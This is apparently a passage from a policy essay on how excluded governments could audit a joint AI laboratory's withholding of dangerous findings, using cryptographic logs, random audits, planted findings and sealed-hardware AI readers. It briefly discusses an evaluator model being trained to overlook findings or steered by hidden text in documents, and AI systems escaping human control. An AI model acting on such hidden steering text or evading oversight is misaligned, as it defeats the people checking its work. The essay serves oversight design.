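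The condition set by Milgrom and Roberts is also hard to meet for the findings that matter most. If the host country's defence ministry has secretly copied the virus method, the host's rivals would want everyone to know. A panel drawn only from the host's allies might include nobody who wanted to reveal it. Even a reviewer from a rival state would have to prove the theft without publishing the method, and other governments would know that the reviewer had a motive to invent the accusation.

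## How excluded states could check the filtering

A reviewer who accuses the host country of stealing the virus method needs evidence that other governments can check without learning the method. Cryptographers, auditors and arms inspectors have developed ways to provide such evidence. An excluded state could use these methods to find out whether the review office has altered a report, lost a finding or broken its own rules. Most of them work only if someone keeps a complete record of what the AI models produce.

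### A withholding log

American courts have a similar problem with secret surveillance. A judge may order a company such as Google to hand over a suspect's emails, and seal the order so that the suspect doesn't find out. Judges often forget to unseal these orders, and the public can't ask for an order it has never heard of. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public log that would record each order without revealing its contents. Shafi Goldwasser, the cryptographer who argued in 2026 against slowing research, co-wrote the paper. She and Park had earlier made a similar proposal for secret laws in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*.

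The log depends on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code (64 characters for SHA-256, a common one). The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. If the review office publishes the code for its full report on the virus method and releases the report ten years later, anyone can recompute the code and see whether the office has changed a word.

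A hash of a document alone can reveal its contents if they are predictable. Suppose a document contains only the name of an encryption method that has failed. An outsider could hash the names of the hundred methods in common use and see which hash matches. To prevent this, the office adds a long random number to the document before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until it releases the document. The resulting hash is a cryptographic commitment, which hides the document and prevents the office from later substituting a different one.

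The office can then build a withholding log:

1. It publishes a commitment to the first finding it withholds.
2. For each later finding, it hashes the new commitment together with the previous code in the log, and publishes the result.
3. Every government saves the latest code and compares it with the other governments' copies.

If the office later removes entry 40, the codes for entry 41 and every entry after it no longer match. The governments have to compare their copies of the log because the office could otherwise show one version to the host country and another to everyone else.

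A log of this kind proves that the office had a particular document by a particular date. If the OPCW had kept one, the official who told staff to remove all traces of an engineer's assessment from the archive could not have removed the assessment's code from other governments' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the dates on which they found the encryption weaknesses. If each company had published a commitment on the day of its discovery, it could later open the commitment to prove how long it had waited to tell the government.

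The log reveals the number and timing of its entries. Frankle and colleagues point out that in an area with little crime, news that a local judge has approved surveillance could alert a criminal gang. If three entries appear in the week after the joint laboratory starts testing a new cipher, outsiders will likewise guess what they concern. The office could hide this pattern by publishing exactly 50 entries every week, using blank ones to make up the number. Auditors could safely open every blank entry to confirm that it is empty.

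A discovery in mathematics could also break the log. For very sensitive records, Frankle and colleagues suggest commitments that hide a document even from someone with unlimited computing power, such as the Pedersen commitment. It treats the document as a number, *m*, and combines it with a random number, *r*, and two public constants, *g* and *h*:

*C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*.

Suppose the office secretly knows that *h* = *g*^5. It commits to document 10 with the random number 2, which gives *g*^(10 + 5 × 2) = *g*^20. Later it claims that the document was number 5 and the random number was 3, which also gives *g*^20, so nobody can tell that it has swapped the documents.

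Finding that 5 from *g* and *h* is normally infeasible. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the same kind of problem being hard. But an office withholding an attack on elliptic curves might be able to find the 5, and whoever chose the constants might already know it, as with Dual EC. Commitments made with a hash function don't have this weakness, though they could fail if the models found an attack on the hash function.

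### Findings that never enter the log

Nobody can audit a finding that the office never entered. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot force a log to match real events. Their design offers some protection because several parties make separate commitments, with the judge committing to the order, the police to their request and the company to the data it hands over. If the police ask for more than the judge allowed, the company can report them. But if the police and the company collude, they can record nothing or record a consistent but false story. The design then relies on a trial judge to ask for the missing records when the evidence reaches court.

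According to MIT News, the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges in 2018. A filtering body would be harder to protect than a court, because there is no trial at the end and because the laboratory and the review office work for the same employer.

Recording would therefore have to start where the AI produces a finding. The laboratory's computers could commit to every result automatically, before any employee reads it. The office would then mark each result as released, withheld or routine. The office could no longer deny having received the virus method, though it could still mark the method as routine.

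The governments would also need to know that the laboratory had no other computers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking what AI chips did in declared work from ruling out undeclared work. They suggest chips that record their own activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use.

An excluded state could look for secret searches by comparing logged work with the chips' total capacity. Ten thousand chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the logs account for 228,000, the other 5% may be idle time or a secret search, and a power meter could help to tell which. Much of the equipment for such checks does not yet exist or has had little testing. Baker and colleagues also designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but an already trained model might need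 far fewer chips to find a weakness in a cipher.

### Random audits

With a complete log, outside auditors can read some of the withheld findings and judge whether the rules justified keeping them secret. Reading everything would take too long and would expose every secret to more people, so they read a random sample. The chance that they find at least one wrongly withheld item depends on how many there are:

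| Items wrongly withheld, out of 1,000 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |

An audit is good at catching an office that habitually withholds too much, but it can easily miss an office that breaks its rules only once, to withhold the most important finding. If that finding were one of 1,000 items, auditors would have to read 900 of them, chosen at random, for a 90% chance of finding it.

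These figures assume that the auditors recognise every wrongly withheld item they read. If they recognise only 70% of them, the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls from 88% to 77%. Finding no wrongly withheld items also doesn't prove that there were none. If the office had wrongly withheld 28 items, a sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

The office must not know in advance which items the auditors will read. The thirty governments can draw the sample themselves. Each picks a number from 0 to 999, publishes a commitment to it, and reveals it once all thirty have committed. The last three digits of the sum give the number of the entry the auditors open. As long as one government picks at random and keeps its number secret until the others have committed, the other 29 cannot steer the result.

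Excluded states should help choose the auditors as well as the sample. A foreign government would have had little reason to trust the appeals panel in the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, because American officials chose all its members. If excluded states nominate auditors, the host will worry, perhaps correctly, that some of them are spies. The host could require auditors to read the findings on site and take out only their votes, but a virologist could still remember a method.

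### Planted findings

Outsiders can test whether the staff overlook important findings by planting findings of their own and tracking what happens to them. An audit of withheld items will not reveal this kind of mistake, which GenBank's staff seem to have made with the early coronavirus genome.

The OPCW tests chemical laboratories in a similar way. It sends them samples containing chemicals it has chosen, which they have to identify. Laboratories must keep passing these tests if they want to analyse samples from real investigations. However, they know they are being tested, so the results show what they can do when they are trying hard.

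To test the review office, an outside team would plant invented findings among those the AI models produce. If the office loses or misfiles one finding in ten, it would have about a 93% chance of mishandling at least one of 25 planted findings. The team would step in before any invented finding reached the thirty governments.

Testing the office with planted findings reveals almost no secrets, but suitable findings are hard to make. A working attack on a cipher would be dangerous to plant, and the office's experts might recognize a fake. The planters could use real but harmless unpublished discoveries, though these would not test how the office handles dangerous ones. Passing such tests is better evidence that the office is competent than that it is honest, because a corrupt office that spotted the plants could handle them perfectly and still hide a real finding on the host's orders.

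### Zero-knowledge checks

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a physical version for nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead is genuine before its owner dismantles it, but the owner does not want to reveal the design.

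The inspector fires neutrons at the warhead and counts how many reach each detector behind it. These counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to make the expected totals equal. If a genuine warhead lets about 600 neutrons reach one detector and 850 reach another, the owner loads 400 and 150. The inspector sees about 1,000 in both places and learns neither original number. A fake that let 700 neutrons reach the first detector would produce a total of 1,100 there.

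The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors with 300 instead of 400 to suit the fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the warhead being checked and which to use on a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If the owner has matched one set to a fake, there is an even chance that the inspector uses it on the genuine warhead and exposes the trick. If the test is repeated ten times, the owner would escape detection less than once in a thousand attempts. The method fails if the warhead that both sides accept as genuine is itself a fake.

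Findings about encryption allow an even simpler check. Suppose the review office reports that an attack can break a common elliptic curve for less than a million dollars a key. Each government makes a fresh key, keeps the secret half and sends the office the public half. If the office returns the secret halves within a day, it has shown that the attack works without revealing how. A finance ministry whose tax system relies on elliptic curves would then know what to replace first. However, the check also reveals which encryption method is weak, which is an idea hazard.

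The check works only if the office admits to having an attack. An office that wanted to hide an attack could return nothing and say that it had failed. The check also would not work for the virus method, because no calculation can confirm it.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also connect a public summary to a secret document. In the courts' version, the police could prove that the email address in their request matched one in a judge's order, without revealing the address. If identifying the order would reveal too much, they could prove only that it was one of the past month's orders. Similarly, the review office could prove that every sentence in its four pages appears unchanged in the full report. The office then couldn't change "40 in 100 attempts" to "2 in 100", but it could still print a sentence about an early test that gave 2 in 100 and leave out the next sentence, about a later test that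 gave 40.

Frankle and colleagues also describe a way for courts to publish totals without revealing any one court's figures. Suppose three national AI offices have withheld 12, 30 and 7 findings. Each office splits its number into three random pieces, some of them negative, that add up to the number. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two offices. Each office then adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the result. The three results add up to 49, so excluded states learn the total, provided all three offices started with their true numbers.

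### An AI reader in a sealed computer

Checking whether the office was right to withhold a 200-page report requires reading it and exercising judgement, which no short calculation can do. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2025 that a capable AI model could be the reader. Both sides would agree on the model, strictly limit what could go in and out, and make sure it kept no memory afterwards. Economists have studied a similar arrangement for inventors, who must describe an idea to sell it but risk having it taken once they do. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents for the inventor and the investor examine the idea inside sealed hardware, which reveals it only if they reach a deal.

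For the review office, the check could work like this:

1. The governments and the office agree on a model and a list of questions, such as "Do the rules require the office to release this finding?", and publish hashes of both.
2. A chip with a sealed section loads the model. The section encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and uses a secret key built into the chip to sign a statement of what it is running.
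3. The office loads the withheld findings, and the chip checks them against the commitments in the log.
4. The model answers yes or no for each finding, and the chip erases everything else.

Having a model pick which findings the human auditors read would greatly improve the audit. Suppose the model flags 90% of wrongly withheld findings and mistakenly flags 1% of the others. If the office has wrongly withheld one finding out of 1,000, the model will flag about 11. The auditors would then read 11 findings instead of 100, and their chance of seeing the wrongly withheld one would rise from 10% to 90%. Most of the flags would be false alarms, so the governments should not treat a flag as proof of wrongdoing.

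Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. Twenty can distinguish among more than a million possibilities, so a government that could ask any questions it liked might slowly extract a method. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand.

An excluded state would also have to trust the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect simple versions of sealed evaluation to be available soon but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced governments. A spy agency that extracted a chip's secret key could forge the signed statement on an ordinary computer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of using features built into chips. If American companies design the chips, a Chinese official will ask whether they contain hidden features.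 *NDAI Agreements* finds that sealed hardware can fully protect an idea only up to a certain value. A method of attacking the world's encryption may be worth more to a spy agency than breaking into the chip would cost.

Someone would also have to check the model, because whoever trained it could have taught it to overlook certain findings, and a withheld document could contain hidden text that steers its answer. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI evaluator would be very useful but would need favourable developments in the technology. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review of the company's risk assessment by its own model, Claude. Claude also read about and judged an incident that the public version redacts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This would do little to reassure an outsider who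 distrusted Anthropic, because Anthropic trained Claude. The thirty governments might accept two models from rival countries, with auditors reading whatever either one flagged.

### Reviewers inside AI companies

Human reviewers already have access to secrets at AI companies. Each company filters its own findings, so the public is in the position of an excluded state. The most active reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

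A second reader can catch errors that almost nobody could spot from a summary. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of newer evidence, but judged that the report did not establish this.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) compared the internal version of the August report with what the public could see. The section assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding some examples from the public, leaving them out made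 its monitoring look stronger than it did with them included.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review, and did neither. Its power to veto still weakened the review as evidence, because an outsider can't tell how many harsher reviews a company has blocked. If a company blocks half of all unfavourable reviews, the published ones will be too favourable on average, even if they are all honest.

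The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. It added that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept a right to redact them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but in November Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly how much was missing, though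 some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's public account of the speed-up from AI shows how a true statement can mislead. Its public report described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

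In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

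A filtering body could easily copy the rule that a reviewer may say whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies and states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including whether they were justified. An excluded state that receives four pages would learn a good deal from an independent reviewer's statement such as "The missing pages would not change a health ministry's plans."

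Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such verdicts. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an expert's conclusion is partly a personal judgement that outsiders cannot examine. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence. The objection is strong for claims about safeguards, where two careful reviewers could easily disagree. It is weaker for the virus method, because virologists have established ways of testing whether a virus escapes immunity. Publishing the evidence for that method would also defeat the purpose of the filter.

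METR works inside these companies because they agreed to let it in. Reviewers acting for excluded states would need a right of access that the host country could not withdraw after an unwelcome report.

### Release dates, appeals and whistleblowers

Every entry in the log could carry a date on which the office must release the finding or justify keeping it secret. Frankle and colleagues would have judges publish at least the date on which a court order's seal expires, so that the public can ask for any order the court forgets to unseal. Timed release suits findings about encryption, because a weakness does little harm once everyone has replaced the affected method. It suits findings about biology less well, since instructions for a dangerous virus may be just as dangerous in twenty years.

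The office could also keep extending the date. To prevent this, it could encrypt a copy and split the key among five governments so that any three could open it but any two would learn nothing. The office could then no longer block the release by refusing it or by destroying its own copy. But three governments could agree to open the copy early, and the host might obtain three pieces of the key. Even if the scheme works, the officials who concealed a finding may have retired by the time anyone finds out.

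An appeal is faster, but someone has to know what to appeal against. In the American courts, the target of a secret search doesn't know about it, companies save money by cooperating, and the police rarely appeal because they might lose and set a precedent. As a result, judges have "literally no appellate guidance" on secret search orders. With a log of withheld findings, a health ministry could at least ask an appeals panel to review a specific entry. A cleared advocate could read the entry and argue for its release without telling the ministry what it contained. The panel would also need members willing to act. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports, but The Next Web noted that it had not done so.

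Employees may know which entry an excluded state should ask about. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and these methods need no new technology. Baker and colleagues agree that the methods are relatively simple but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If 20 people know about a concealment and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it each year, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 64%, compared with 14% if only three people know. As AI models take over more of the laboratory's work, fewer people will need to know about a concealment.

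The log makes whistleblowing less dangerous. An employee can point the auditors to entry 417 instead of carrying the virus method out of the building, and the auditors can dismiss a false accusation by opening the entry. The host country would still need to protect the employee, since the laboratory's staff and their families probably live there and a promise from the laboratory's management would not be enough.

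### A design for the joint laboratory

Suppose the laboratory's models produce 100,000 results a year, and the review office withholds 1,000 of them. The thirty governments could combine the methods in this way:

1. The computers commit to every result before anyone reads it, and all thirty governments keep copies of the log. Engineers from countries that distrust one another install and inspect the recording devices.
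2. Within 30 days, the office marks each result as released, withheld or routine. For withheld results, it cites the rule it relied on and sets a review date no more than two years away.
3. Two AI models from rival countries, running in sealed computers, read everything that the office has not released and flag results that seem to be in the wrong category.
4. Twelve auditors, most of them chosen by the excluded states, read the flagged results and a random sample of 100 others. They publish their votes and the number of results they would have released.
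5. An outside team plants 25 findings a year.
6. Any employee can send the auditors an entry number in confidence, and any government can appeal against an entry.

If the two models together wrongly flagged 1% of results, the auditors would have about 1,000 to read each year, or roughly 85 each. If the models flagged 90% of grave concealments and the auditors recognised 80% of those flagged, the governments would have a 72% chance of catching one through the flags alone. These figures are guesses, but 72% is far better than the 10% chance from a random sample.

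A determined host could still get around the design. It could write rules so loose that the auditors would find no violations. It could let its defence ministry copy the virus method from a screen. The log would not show this, because it records what the office withheld, not who has seen it. A record of who opened each file would help, unless an authorised reader passed the method on. The host could also recruit auditors as spies or refuse them visas. It could expel them all, as Iraq shut out UNSCOM, though every government would notice that.

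Evasion is hardest to detect when the host never logs the work. The host could copy a model to one of its own military data centres and search for weapons there. The auditors and the AI readers would have no record of the search to read, and the planted findings would all still reach the right place. If only three people in the laboratory knew about the copy, the chance of catching it within a year would fall from 72% to 14%, which is the chance that one of the three would report it.
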